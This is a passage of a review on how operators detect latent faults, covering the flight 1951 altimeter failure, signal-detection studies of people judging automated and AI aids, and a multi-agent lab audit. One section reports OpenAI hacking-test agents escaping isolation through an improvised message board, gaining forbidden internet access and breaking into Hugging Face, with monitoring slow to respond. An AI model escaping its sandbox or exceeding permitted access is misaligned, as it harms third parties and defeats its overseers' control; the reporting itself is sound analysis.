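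Pilots reported so few altimeter errors that Boeing could not tell how common they were. It estimated that in 2008 the altimeters on all aircraft of this generation gave a false height without a warning 456 times. In ten months, the aircraft that crashed had nearly a third as many false readings by itself, though some of those may have come with a warning. It seems more likely that the estimate was far too low than that this aircraft was exceptionally faulty, since recordings from other airlines also contained several times as many errors as their pilots had reported.

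In 2004, Boeing's safety review board considered two cases from 2003 in which the autothrottle had gone into its landing mode too early, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough indications to step in. The Dutch Safety Board (2010), in its summary of the investigation, accepts that crews had always coped with similar altimeter problems before flight 1951.

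The record of safe recoveries was weaker evidence of pilots' reliability than it seemed. Boeing's figures list only seven reports of the landing mode engaging early up to the end of 2008. Even if crews failed to recover in 35% of such cases, there would be a 5% chance that all seven ended safely. The unreported cases would have made a better test, but nobody had counted them.

#### What the crew could see

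The left altimeter began to give false heights soon after take-off. The table covers the last eleven minutes of the flight.

| Time | What happened | What the crew could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10:15 to about 10:19 | The landing gear warning sounded several times during the descent | The warnings, and at times −8 feet on the captain's display |
| 10:23:43 | The warning sounded again at 2,000 feet | The warning, and −8 feet on the captain's display |
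| By 10:24:23 | The autothrottle cut thrust to idle | The word RETARD on both main displays, and the thrust levers at idle |
| 10:24:46 | The aircraft reached its proper descent path at 1,300 feet | A speed of 169 knots, slightly above the selected 160 |
| 10:25:23 | Speed fell below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet | The falling airspeed and rising nose, and later a flashing frame around the airspeed |
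| 10:25:47 | The stall warning began at 460 feet | A vibrating control column |

The crew had noticed that the altimeter was faulty. The captain said "radio altimeter" during the early warnings. Just over a minute before the stall warning, the safety pilot, who was there to observe the training flight, mentioned a radio altimeter failure, and the captain agreed. But their manuals and training did not explain that a fault in the left altimeter could make the autothrottle cut the thrust, and the crew did not know what the fault was doing to the aircraft.

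The approach made that effect harder to see. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway while it was above its proper descent path. It had to lose height and speed, normally with the engines at idle, so a pilot who saw the levers at idle had good reason to think that all was well. For the first minute or so, the word RETARD was the only indication that the autothrottle would not hold the selected speed.

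The symptom became plain at 10:25:23, when the aircraft was flying below the speed the crew had selected and the engines stayed at idle. The stall warning came 24 seconds later. During those 24 seconds, the pilots were finishing the landing checklist, and the captain asked the safety pilot to alert the cabin crew. Under the airline's rules, they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because they were not yet ready to land.

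The first officer responded to the warning by pushing the thrust levers forward. The captain then took control, which probably interrupted the first officer, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back. The crew selected full thrust nine seconds after the warning began, but by then the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet.

The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the crew could not have known the autothrottle was using the false height, and also that they failed to monitor their speed and pitch. The two findings are consistent because a pilot could add thrust without knowing why it had gone. Nothing in the cockpit explained the loss, but for 24 seconds the instruments showed that the aircraft was too slow.

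#### Whether a warning to pilots would have helped

Since 2004, Boeing had instructed crews in a manual that if a radio altimeter was out of order before departure, they should not use the associated autothrottle for landing. After the accident, the Board asked Boeing whether the same rule should apply when an altimeter failed in flight. Boeing replied that a checklist has to start from a failure that pilots can readily identify, but this one triggered no alert. It also argued that pilots would lose equipment that might still work, since the second altimeter was there as a backup.

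The first point is a fair objection to a checklist, but the Board held that even without one, Boeing should have told pilots in 2004 how a false height could affect other systems. That seems right, because the captain of flight 1951 had seen or suspected the false height several minutes before the thrust fell. If he had known how the autothrottle would respond to it, he would have had a reason to watch the speed or control the thrust by hand.

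Comparing the two altimeters would have been a more direct remedy. From 2006, new aircraft of this type had software that allowed the landing mode only if the two readings were within 20 feet of each other. The autothrottle on the aircraft that crashed could not run this software, and tests after the accident showed that the software did not always prevent the problem.

### Errors that people remember later

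The person who caused a latent fault sometimes remembers the mistake later. Saward (2017), in *Individual Latent Error Detection (I-LED) in UK Naval Aircraft Maintenance*, studied naval air engineers who realized after finishing a job that they had made a mistake in it. As a Royal Navy engineer officer, he had noticed that this could happen without any inspection or formal check to prompt it. His examples of such mistakes include leaving a tool in an engine bay and not putting the cap back on an oil reservoir.

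Saward collected cases through group interviews and diaries. He found that times, places and other cues helped engineers remember errors. Deliberately reviewing past work seemed most effective within two hours of the error and while the engineer was still in the same surroundings. He also designed and tested ways to encourage such reviews, including picture cards and a "stop, look and listen" routine.

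The two-hour limit may reflect engineers' schedules rather than their memory. After a few hours, an engineer may have gone home or started another job, and so have fewer reminders and less chance to think back. The interviews and diaries also could not include errors that nobody ever remembered, so they can't show what share of mistakes engineers catch this way.

Memory can provide evidence of a fault when the machine does not. A missing oil cap may not affect the pilot's readings until a lot of oil has escaped, but the engineer may remember putting the cap down on a bench. This memory is like the direct error hypotheses in Allwood's study because it points to a particular error at once. The engineer can usually confirm the error by going back to look.

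### What no operator could have sensed

An operator cannot detect a fault when everything they can perceive would be just as likely without it. Their sensitivity (d′) is then zero, however experienced or attentive they are. Lowering their criterion for suspicion does not help, because they will still be suspicious equally often whether or not the fault is present. For example, an operator who suspects an idle pump on 5% of the days when it is sound will also suspect it on 5% of the days when it is faulty.

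The crew of flight 1951 could not see from the cockpit that the aircraft had recorded 148 false heights, because most of them were only in the flight recordings. They also could not have worked out why the altimeter was reading −8 feet, since investigators who later tested the surviving parts in a laboratory could not explain it either.

Whether someone can suspect a latent fault depends on what they know. If an engineer leaves a spanner in an aircraft's engine bay, the pilots have no abnormal reading to notice until the spanner damages something, but the engineer may remember leaving it there. A pilot who feels uneasy before take-off is either reacting to something else, such as an untidy maintenance log, or uneasy by coincidence.

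## Errors of AI models that look like normal output

The false height on flight 1951 was absurd, since no aircraft flies at −8 feet, but a wrong answer from an AI model often looks normal. Most such models are *learned*, meaning developers fit them to examples instead of writing rules. Suppose a mechanic asks a language model, a learned model that produces text, for the working pressure of a valve. The model answers "16 bar" in a clear, grammatical sentence. The sentence is equally clear whether the manual gives 16 bar or 10 bar. A mechanic who judges only by the wording therefore has a sensitivity (d′) of zero, and can do better only by comparing the content with something they know or can look up.

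A model can also get worse without displaying a warning. Conditions may have changed since last year, when its training data was collected, or its developer may have installed a new version without changing the screen the operator sees. Such changes make it harder for operators to learn what is normal. An operator can get used to the sound of a pump over many years, but a model may word its answer to the same question differently each time and behave differently after an update.

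A user can therefore suspect that a particular answer is wrong or that the model has become less reliable. A decline in reliability is a fault in the ordinary sense, but an isolated error may be normal for an imperfect model. Confirming that one answer is wrong is only weak evidence of a decline, because a model that is right 90% of the time also gives wrong answers when nothing has changed. If the suspected decline is from 90% to 80%, each wrong answer doubles the odds that it has happened. If it is from 75% to 65%, each one multiplies the odds by 1.4.

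### Judging one answer at a time

People can be worst at correcting the answers that most need it. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people in Switzerland predicted how well 20 American high-school students had done in a maths test. For each student, they saw a profile with nine facts, such as the student's favourite subject, and a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. They knew that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Of the participants, 184 could adjust the predictions, and nobody learned during the experiment how accurate they were.

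Participants were less likely to adjust predictions with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust them, they tended to make smaller changes. Their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, yet they were more confident in the results (48 points out of 100) than people who had to accept the predictions unchanged (41 points).

The model's largest errors were probably for students whose results did not match their profiles, such as a student with every apparent advantage who did badly on the day. The participants saw only the profile that the model used, so a badly wrong prediction would have looked reasonable to them too. The experiment is good evidence that a human check adds little when the person has only the model's information, but it can't show how well people do when they know more.

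#### Following a ship's decision aid

In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship that was heading for a collision with another. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and each student had eight seconds to decide. The students could also see for themselves the situation that the advice concerned. The researchers had chosen Caskade's errors in advance, so it was not a learned model, but its wrong recommendations appeared in the same box and the same form as its correct ones.

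In the second of two experiments, 56 students each received 32 recommendations to turn, of which eight were wrong. They followed 75.3% of the correct recommendations and 56.6% of the wrong ones. If rejecting a recommendation counts as reporting an error, the students had a hit rate of 43% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, which gives a d′ of only about 0.5.

Part of the difference came from the difficulty of the scenarios rather than from students spotting errors. Students followed advice less often in difficult scenarios, where it was hard to judge which way to turn, and Caskade made all its errors in moderate or difficult ones. If students had responded only to difficulty, they would have followed about 73% of the correct recommendations and 68% of the wrong ones. Difficulty therefore accounts for roughly a third of the difference, so students probably did recognize some errors.

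The 56.6% figure also needs caution, because the true rate may be nearer to half. Pharmer and colleagues separately report that students followed 45.9% of wrong recommendations to turn left and 53.8% of wrong recommendations to turn right, and no average of those two rates can reach 56.6%.

It is also unclear how bad the wrong advice was. Caskade's advice counted as wrong if it was the opposite of the turn with the best combined score for safety, efficiency and following the rules of navigation. The ships passed about 57 pixels apart on average when students followed wrong advice, but only about 21 pixels apart when they rejected it. Some of the "wrong" turns may therefore have been safe but inefficient or against the rules, so a student who accepted one was not necessarily fooled.

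#### What transparency changed

Researchers call an aid *transparent* if users can find out what it is doing and why. Half of the 56 students saw Caskade's confidence as a figure beside each recommendation. These students followed 76.2% of correct recommendations and 60.6% of wrong ones, while the other students followed 74.5% and 51.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the confidence figures didn't significantly affect trust or safety.

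The figures did not give the students much help, as a comparison with Caskade's actual accuracy shows.

| Scenario | Confidence displayed | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 |
| Difficult | 65–69% | 7 of 12 |

The confidence figures ranked the scenarios correctly but greatly understated the differences between them. Caskade was always right when its confidence was 77% and barely better than a coin toss when it was 67%, which few people would guess from the numbers. The result is therefore evidence against this display, but it doesn't show that confidence figures are useless. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency generally made people working with automation more accurate.

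Explaining how the aid worked looked more promising. In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that Caskade took the rules of navigation into account, including a preference for turning right. They followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in a 2020 study in which the aid ignored the rules. They also followed only 68% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 85% in the earlier study. Students who knew that the aid accounted for the rule may have seen advice to break it as deliberate. But these were separate studies, and the aid had changed along with the instructions, so the explanation may not have caused the improvement. Each student also saw only four wrong recommendations.

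### Noticing a decline in reliability

In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how much worse an aid has to get before people report it. They reanalysed data from an experiment that three of them had published earlier that year. Sixty participants worked with an automated aid that inspected smartphone screens for scratches. Each completed 12 scenarios, which combined two initial levels of reliability, three sizes of decline and two types of error (false alarms and misses).

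Each scenario began with a training phase of 60 screens, or 100 if the participant needed more, in which the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. Participants then saw 100 more screens, on which the aid's reliability was either the same as in training or five or ten percentage points lower, with no message announcing the change. They checked each of the aid's judgments and pressed a "Failure" button when they first concluded that the aid had become less reliable and was not just having a run of bad luck.

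#### The psychometric function

A *psychometric function* is a curve that relates the strength of a stimulus to the probability that a person responds to it. Here the stimulus is the loss of reliability, L, in percentage points. The response is having pressed the button by a certain point, which Tan and colleagues set at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 screens. They fitted a curve of this form for each point and each initial reliability:

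P(reported) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + βL))

The value of α determines how often people report a decline when there is none, and β determines how steeply reports increase with the size of the loss. The *detection threshold* is the loss at which the probability of a report reaches 50%. This happens when α + βL is zero, so the threshold is −α/β. For example, after 100 screens with the aid that began at 90%, α was −2.359 and β was 0.514, so the threshold was 4.6 points.

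| Screens seen | Threshold, aid began at 75% | Threshold, aid began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The experiment included no loss greater than ten points, so the thresholds above ten are extrapolations. The two columns differ reliably only from 80 screens onwards. By then, people doubted the aid that had started out better only after a larger loss.

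#### When people report and how much decline it takes

The original analysis measured when participants first pressed the button. It found that they reported larger declines sooner and more accurately, and that they were slower but more accurate with the more reliable aid. A reporting time is how long people take to report a decline of a given size, while a threshold is the smallest decline that half of them report within a given time.

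The two measures can rank people differently. Suppose one inspector reports every ten-point loss by the 30th screen but never reports a five-point loss, while another reports both at the 70th screen. The first reports sooner on average, but the second has the lower threshold after 100 screens because only the second reports five-point losses. The threshold analysis also includes people who never report anything, but average reporting times can leave them out.

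A low threshold is not always a sign of skill, however. Someone who presses the button at random will eventually report every decline, along with many that never happened. The fitted curves give these probabilities of a report within 100 screens, for a participant with an average readiness to press the button:

| Actual loss | Aid began at 75% | Aid began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
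| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

When the less reliable aid had not declined, people still reported a decline almost a third of the time. If such reports give the false-alarm rate, sensitivity (d′) to a five-point loss is about 1.0 with the 75% aid and 1.5 with the 90% aid. Participants were thus better at detecting a decline in the more reliable aid, even though their threshold was higher. They used a stricter criterion with that aid, as Tan and colleagues suggest, but they also had clearer evidence. A five-point loss raises the 90% aid's errors by half, from 10 to 15 in 100, but raises the 75% aid's errors by only a fifth, from 25 to 30.

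People would have found it hard to do much better. An observer who knew the original error rate and counted errors over 100 screens would have a d′ of about 1.1 with the 75% aid and 1.5 with the 90% aid, if the errors occurred at random. The comparison is rough, because the experimenters may have spaced the errors more evenly than chance would. But it suggests that people missed small declines mainly because 100 screens contain too little evidence, and only partly because they were inattentive or too trusting.

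More evidence takes time to collect. Someone counting errors would need to check about 270 outputs to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, assuming they want to catch a real fall 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when accuracy hasn't changed. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89% would take about 5,900 checks. A user who checks one output in ten would have to work through ten times as many outputs to make the same number of checks.

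The participants had advantages over ordinary users. They had a stable training period for comparison, they checked every output, and they knew that the aid might get worse, as it did in two-thirds of the scenarios. The loss also seems to have been present from the start of the monitoring phase, so the experiment tested a small sudden drop rather than a slow drift, which could gradually change the user's idea of normal. Tan and colleagues cite studies by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people revised their view of an aid's reliability, but often later than the reliability changed.

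### Errors in a team of AI agents

Some users now supervise several AI systems that also check one another. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how one scientist directed a team of *agents*, language models that can use software and instruments. The team used X-rays from an accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York to map how tiny rods packed together in a film. A lead agent turned the scientist's instructions into tasks for four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and wrote reports.

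The researchers kept all the messages from three sessions totaling more than 50 hours. They then had another AI model find each correction and trace who introduced the error and who first caught it.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Introduced by the lead agent | 61% | 45% | 45% |
| Introduced by specialist agents | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| Introduced by the scientist | 6% | 6% | 5% |
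| Caught by the lead agent | 47% | 41% | 48% |
| Caught by specialist agents | 33% | 51% | 34% |
| Caught by the scientist | 20% | 9% | 18% |

No message showed who had introduced the remaining errors. The scientist caught 3 of the specialist agents' 24 errors (12%) in the first session, 8 of 64 (12%) in the second and 15 of 57 (26%) in the third. The lead agent caught between 40% and 50% of the specialists' errors.

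These percentages include only errors that somebody caught, so they are not hit rates. If the specialists made another 57 errors in the third session that nobody noticed, the scientist would have caught 13% of the total, not 26%. The audit also credits whoever caught an error first, so if an agent corrected an error at once, the scientist had not missed it. The scientist could not have followed everything, because the agents produced about 6.6 million tokens (words or parts of words), which would take hundreds of hours to read.

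The scientist often caught errors by looking at results. In the third session, the team had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting, but the scientist saw on a plot that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct but had no effect, so rereading it would not have revealed the fault. A specialist agent then fixed the program. The scientist also noticed that the measurements were drifting towards the wrong kind of crystal packing, and that the analysis had assigned orientations to data with no valid peaks.

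Agents often found problems through code and logs, and they also corrected the scientist. For example, they caught a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. These cases fit Luthra and colleagues' suggestion that people and agents detect different errors. But the study covers one scientist at one instrument, and its counts depend on the AI model's labels. Two models from another developer checked every correction and confirmed 84% and 79% of the chains linking an error to those who introduced, caught and fixed it.

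### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, noticed and confirmed an attack before anyone knew which AI model was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's network. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The timeline follows the two companies' accounts, including OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

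| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access | The wider implications were not yet clear |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
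| 5 July | An internal OpenAI service failed and set off an alert | Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control, and took the service offline |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring flagged an intrusion | The security team cut off the intruder's access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack but did not know which model had carried it out |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began to investigate |
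| 20 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the stolen credentials it was asking about | OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

The date the intrusion ended comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of a later report by Hugging Face. The exchange on 20 July comes from the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face a few days earlier, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. Willison dates this contact to 16 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 17 July.

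At Hugging Face, a language model sorted through security records, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. This resembles the threshold account of suspicion, except that software added up the evidence. The company could confirm the intrusion and stop it without a full diagnosis. It could learn what the intruder had done from its records, but OpenAI held most of the evidence of where the agents came from.

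OpenAI had that evidence but also a ready explanation for it. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, so suspicious activity from them is much less alarming than the same activity from an accounting program. The responders on 27 June correctly traced the activity to a test, which probably made it seem less urgent. Information also did not pass from one group to another. OpenAI states that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was.

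The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. But hardly anyone who read only the June alert would have predicted a break-in at another company.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, and the research group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour (METR, 2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated through the message board, so the agent that OpenAI's team saw in May was an early sign of a much larger problem. But Redwood Research notes that the investigation did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report. The dates of OpenAI's alerts therefore rest mainly on the company's own account.

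### What carries over from older automation

Caskade was not a modern AI model, and apparently neither was the scratch-inspection aid, but users see only the output. If a learned model replaced the script behind Caskade and gave the same advice with the same errors, students would have no reason to respond differently unless someone told them about the change. Findings about simple recommendations should therefore carry over to AI models that give simple recommendations. These findings include the tendency to accept wrong advice and the stricter criterion that people apply to an aid with a good record, which also appeared in the older experiments on complacency.

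The need for independent evidence carries over too, as the plot of measurements showed in the X-ray experiment.

The argument is weaker for models that write text, because a language model can add a convincing explanation to a wrong answer, while a recommendation to turn left comes without reasons. The explanation might make people less suspicious, or it might give an expert more details to check and so more chances to find a mistake. Pharmer's and Tan's experiments can't settle this, because their aids gave no explanations. Researchers could test this by giving people the same wrong answers with and without explanations, and in polished and clumsy wording, and measuring hits and false alarms for each version.

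These studies also don't show whether what people learn about one version of a model helps or misleads them after an update. A user who knows that the old version was bad at arithmetic may keep checking the new version's sums and miss a new weakness in its summaries. Gan and Gan's model of declining human skill doesn't help here either, because it covers only known failures. If a checker becomes less reliable without anyone noticing, nobody has a reason to resume training or review its work more strictly.

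## From suspicion to a confirmed fault

Someone who suspects that an AI model has become less reliable, or that an altimeter is giving false readings, has to decide what to do before they know whether they are right. They can watch more closely, consult an independent source, run a test, tell someone, move the system to a safer state or take control. Bainbridge (1983) describes an operator who finds the automation working incorrectly and then calls a more experienced operator or takes over. An operator who only suspects a fault may need to find out more before doing either.

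### Choosing what to do

Finding out more takes time, and a real fault may do harm in the meantime. The check can also interfere with the work. In the interviews by Klein and colleagues, surgeons who stopped to run a test prolonged the operation, and firefighters had to limit their radio calls to keep channels free for critical messages.

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a cooling pump is failing, and a 15-minute test would confirm or rule out the fault. Shutting the plant down stops any harm at once but wastes 300 units if the pump is sound. Running at reduced load costs 2 units a minute and cuts the harm from a failing pump by 90%. The table gives the average cost of each choice, excluding the cost of shutting down when the pump is failing, because the operator would have to do that anyway.

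| Harm per minute if the pump is failing | Test at full load | Reduce load, then test | Shut down at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 31.5 | 270 |
| 100 | 150 | 45 | 270 |
| 3,000 | 4,500 | 480 | 270 |

Testing at full load is best when the harm is below about 22 units a minute, and shutting down immediately is best when it is above about 1,600. In between, it is best to reduce the load and then test. The cruiser commander made a similar choice when he doubted the missile report but kept his defences up.

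The time an operator can afford to wait also depends on how strong the suspicion is. If p is the probability of a fault, h the harm per minute and C the cost of a needless shutdown, waiting t minutes at full load for a decisive test is better than shutting down at once only if

p × h × t < (1 − p) × C.

With a harm of 100 units a minute, the operator can wait up to 27 minutes when the probability is 10%, but only 3 minutes when it is 50%.

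Operators can rarely calculate this on the spot, but they can set a time limit in advance. One surgeon told Klein and colleagues that if the team could not identify the duct from the gallbladder within five more minutes, they would switch to open surgery. The firefighter with the mental egg timer used a similar rule. A limit helps because each extra minute of waiting can seem harmless by itself.

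Taking control can also test a suspicion. If an aircraft stops swaying when the pilot disconnects the autopilot, the autopilot becomes a more likely cause, although the swaying could have stopped by coincidence. But a pilot flying by hand may correct a slow drift without noticing it, and so lose the evidence. Taking control doesn't reveal a false airspeed reading if the pilot then flies by the same reading.

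### Three nights to get a test

The nurse who suspected that a premature baby was having seizures could watch him and report what she saw, but she needed a physician's support to get tests. She cared for him every night and recorded the tremors in his chart, but at first the doctors disagreed with her. On the second night, the tremors were stronger and he was also thrusting his tongue slightly. This looked like sucking, but babies born that early don't normally have a sucking reflex.

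By the third night, she had convinced one physician. After the tests found the brain bleed, the baby received phenobarbital, a drug that suppresses seizures. The seizures stopped, and by her account the baby eventually went home with no damage.

The nurse kept watching and reporting, and on the second night she got better evidence. But evidence that strengthens one person's suspicion may not convince someone who started out more doubtful. Suppose the nurse had thought seizures 20% likely and the doctors 2%. Signs that were 16 times as common with seizures as without would have raised her estimate to 80% but theirs to only 25%.

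They may also have disagreed about the value of a test. Nobody really expected the baby to live, so the doctors may have thought the result would make little difference. This is speculation, because Klein and colleagues give only the nurse's account.

The case doesn't show how much harm the delay did. A scan on the third night could not show whether the bleeding had begun on the first. The baby's recovery doesn't mean that waiting was safe, since another baby with the same signs might have died.

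### Passing on a concern

A concern without a named cause is hard to pass on because the listener doesn't know what to test. "Something is wrong with the pump" could mean a worn bearing, a blocked pipe or a bad gauge, and each needs a different check. The listener also has to judge how far to trust the speaker's unease, usually without knowing how often that person has been right before.

Naming a cause is not always enough. The nurse had named seizures from the start, but it was the instructor who suspected a baby was septic who got a response straight away. She recalled telling the doctor that they were in big trouble with this baby and listing an unstable temperature, an odd colour, lethargy and a heel that was still bleeding. She doesn't mention naming an infection, but the doctor could check each sign himself.

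The two cases differ in too many ways to show that the list of signs explains their different outcomes, but it probably helped. In the Dutch study of surgical wards, the signs behind nurses' worry also improved predictions more than the worry alone did. An operator who can't name a fault can still report which reading looks odd, what they expected instead and when the difference began.

The Dutch study found that nurses' worry helped predict deterioration, which gives some support to rules that let nurses call for help on worry alone. But it didn't test whether such rules prevent deterioration. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar wards with and without the rule, and count needless calls as well as emergencies.

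Such a rule mainly increases reporting, because it lets nurses call for help on weaker evidence but doesn't make them better at recognizing sick patients. If 18% of worries are right, as in an earlier example, responders will make between four and five needless visits for each justified one. That may be worthwhile if a visit takes ten minutes and sometimes saves a life.

The nurse who suspected seizures needed a second opinion or a test. A right to raise a concern might not have helped her, because the doctors had already heard her concern and disagreed.

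### When alarms are often false

In the first ship-control experiment in *Fault management in supervisory control* (2000), Kerstholt and Passenier found that students took longer to diagnose disturbances when some alarms were false. One reason for the poor performance was *tunnel vision*, the tendency to deal with one disturbance at a time even when several need attention. If a false alarm takes four minutes to diagnose and a real fault occurs just after it, the operator doesn't look into the real fault for about four minutes. A 30-second look at both could help the operator decide which to diagnose first. Gawron gives the 1972 crash of Eastern Flight 401 as an example of tunnel vision.

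Operators who concentrate on diagnosing one fault may also stop watching for new ones. In an earlier ship-control study, *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*, participants supervised four independent subsystems and had to request more information to find the cause of a deviation. They generally neglected monitoring while they dealt with a fault.

#### Why operators dismiss a true alarm

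After repeated false alarms, operators can come to believe that the alarm is usually false and respond late, or not at all, to a true one. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*. Operators who stop checking alarms also stop finding out which were true, so that belief may go uncorrected until a serious fault occurs.

Operators can have good reason to distrust an alarm that they should still check. Suppose only 1 alarm in 100 is true, a missed fault causes a loss of 1,000 units, and a quick check causes a loss of 1. Ignoring an alarm then loses 10 units on average, so the operator should check every one, although 99 checks in 100 will find nothing. But if other urgent work raises the loss from a check to 20 units, ignoring the alarm becomes the better choice. Operators may therefore dismiss alarms because they are overloaded rather than careless, and reminding them to take alarms seriously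 won't give them more time.

Distrust can also spread from one alarm to another. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) considers an air traffic control system in which the alert for two aircraft getting too close is often false and sounds the same as other alerts. Controllers might then disregard the other alerts too. Distinct sounds would help them distrust only the unreliable alert.

More false alarms don't always make people perform worse. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer a cursor while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. When the alert had a lower threshold, pilots took longer to respond in some conditions, but they separated real conflicts from harmless aircraft much better (d′ of 3.38 versus 1.89). They also steered more accurately, perhaps because the alert missed fewer conflicts and they could spend less time watching the traffic.

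Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large gain in d′. Responding later gave pilots more time to see where the aircraft were going, but each threshold was also tested on a different group of twelve pilots, so differences between the groups may have contributed. Ordinary alerts were only slightly less reliable at the low threshold, where about 72% were true, than at the high one, where about 78% were. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an alarm that is false 99 times in 100, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying the result to such alarms.

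### Graded alarms

A *graded alarm* indicates how likely or serious a problem is, so that operators can respond quickly to strong warnings and leave weak ones until they have time. Wickens and Colcombe compared an ordinary alert with one that added a middle level for aircraft that would pass close to the limit of safe distance. They found no general benefit. In the first experiment, pilots steered about 7% less accurately with the graded alert. They responded to conflicts faster with it when steering was easy, but more slowly when steering was hard. In the second experiment, the graded alert made pilots less accurate at judging conflicts when steering was hard.

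The design of the alert may explain this disappointing result. The graded alert's strong warnings were hardly more reliable than ordinary alerts. In the first experiment, 81% of strong warnings were true, compared with 78% of ordinary alerts, and in the second, 71% compared with 72%. The graded alert's middle level was right only about half the time. Pilots therefore had an extra signal to interpret, but little reason to treat a strong warning differently from an ordinary alert.

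Graded alarms may work better if the levels differ more in how often they are true. If 95% of strong warnings and 20% of weak ones were true, operators would know which to check first. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1988 study by Sorkin and colleagues in which a graded alert helped people with the task it monitored when steering was difficult.

### Help with diagnosis

Kerstholt and Passenier's second experiment suggests that people handle faults better when they have to take part in the diagnosis. Students took more wrong actions with an automatic support tool than with an interactive one that required them to enter the symptoms, although both gave the same advice.

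The automatic tool recommended the correct action, so bad advice can't have caused the errors. Students who had not looked at the symptoms may not have understood the advice well enough to carry it out, or may not have trusted it. *Fault management in supervisory control* doesn't establish which explanation is right.

After the researchers removed both tools, students who had used the interactive one worked in a more structured way but did not perform better. The interactive tool therefore seems to have improved decisions while students had it, but there is no evidence that it made them better at managing faults without help. It also required extra work, which could be a serious drawback in an emergency.

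Klein and colleagues cite related findings from studies of advisory software. Layton and colleagues found that people missed flaws in a solution the machine had generated. Guerlain and colleagues instead had software criticize the person's own analysis, which helped with cases that were difficult for either the person or the machine alone. Operators may therefore be better at confirming faults when they are asked for their own diagnosis first than when they are asked to approve the machine's.

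### Practice with failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people supervise an automated aid better after they have seen it fail. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When the aid detected a fault, it raised an alarm, named the cause and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During practice, it missed two of ten faults for one group and none for the other.

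In the test, the aid missed two more faults and then gave one wrong diagnosis. The results cover 23 students.

| | Practised with missed faults | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information per minute, before faults | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

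Warning students that the aid could miss faults was evidently a poor substitute for letting them experience it. Students who had practised with misses looked at the system about a third more often while the aid reported nothing wrong, and far fewer of them overlooked the first fault it missed. Those who had only been warned caught up by the second missed fault, presumably because they had learned from the first. Practice is therefore most valuable when the first missed fault could be disastrous.

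The practice made students better at suspecting faults but not at confirming them. They had learned that the aid could miss a fault, but they still trusted its diagnosis when it reported one. In a 2006 study by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, described by Bahner and colleagues, students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look for faults more often when the aid reported none. Operators may therefore need practice with both missed faults and wrong diagnoses.

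*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested how long seeing an aid make one wrong diagnosis protects people from accepting another. Eighty-eight engineering students worked with a similar aid, and half of them saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen it fail accepted that diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, so the protection may have lasted through two hours of good performance. But only 11 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

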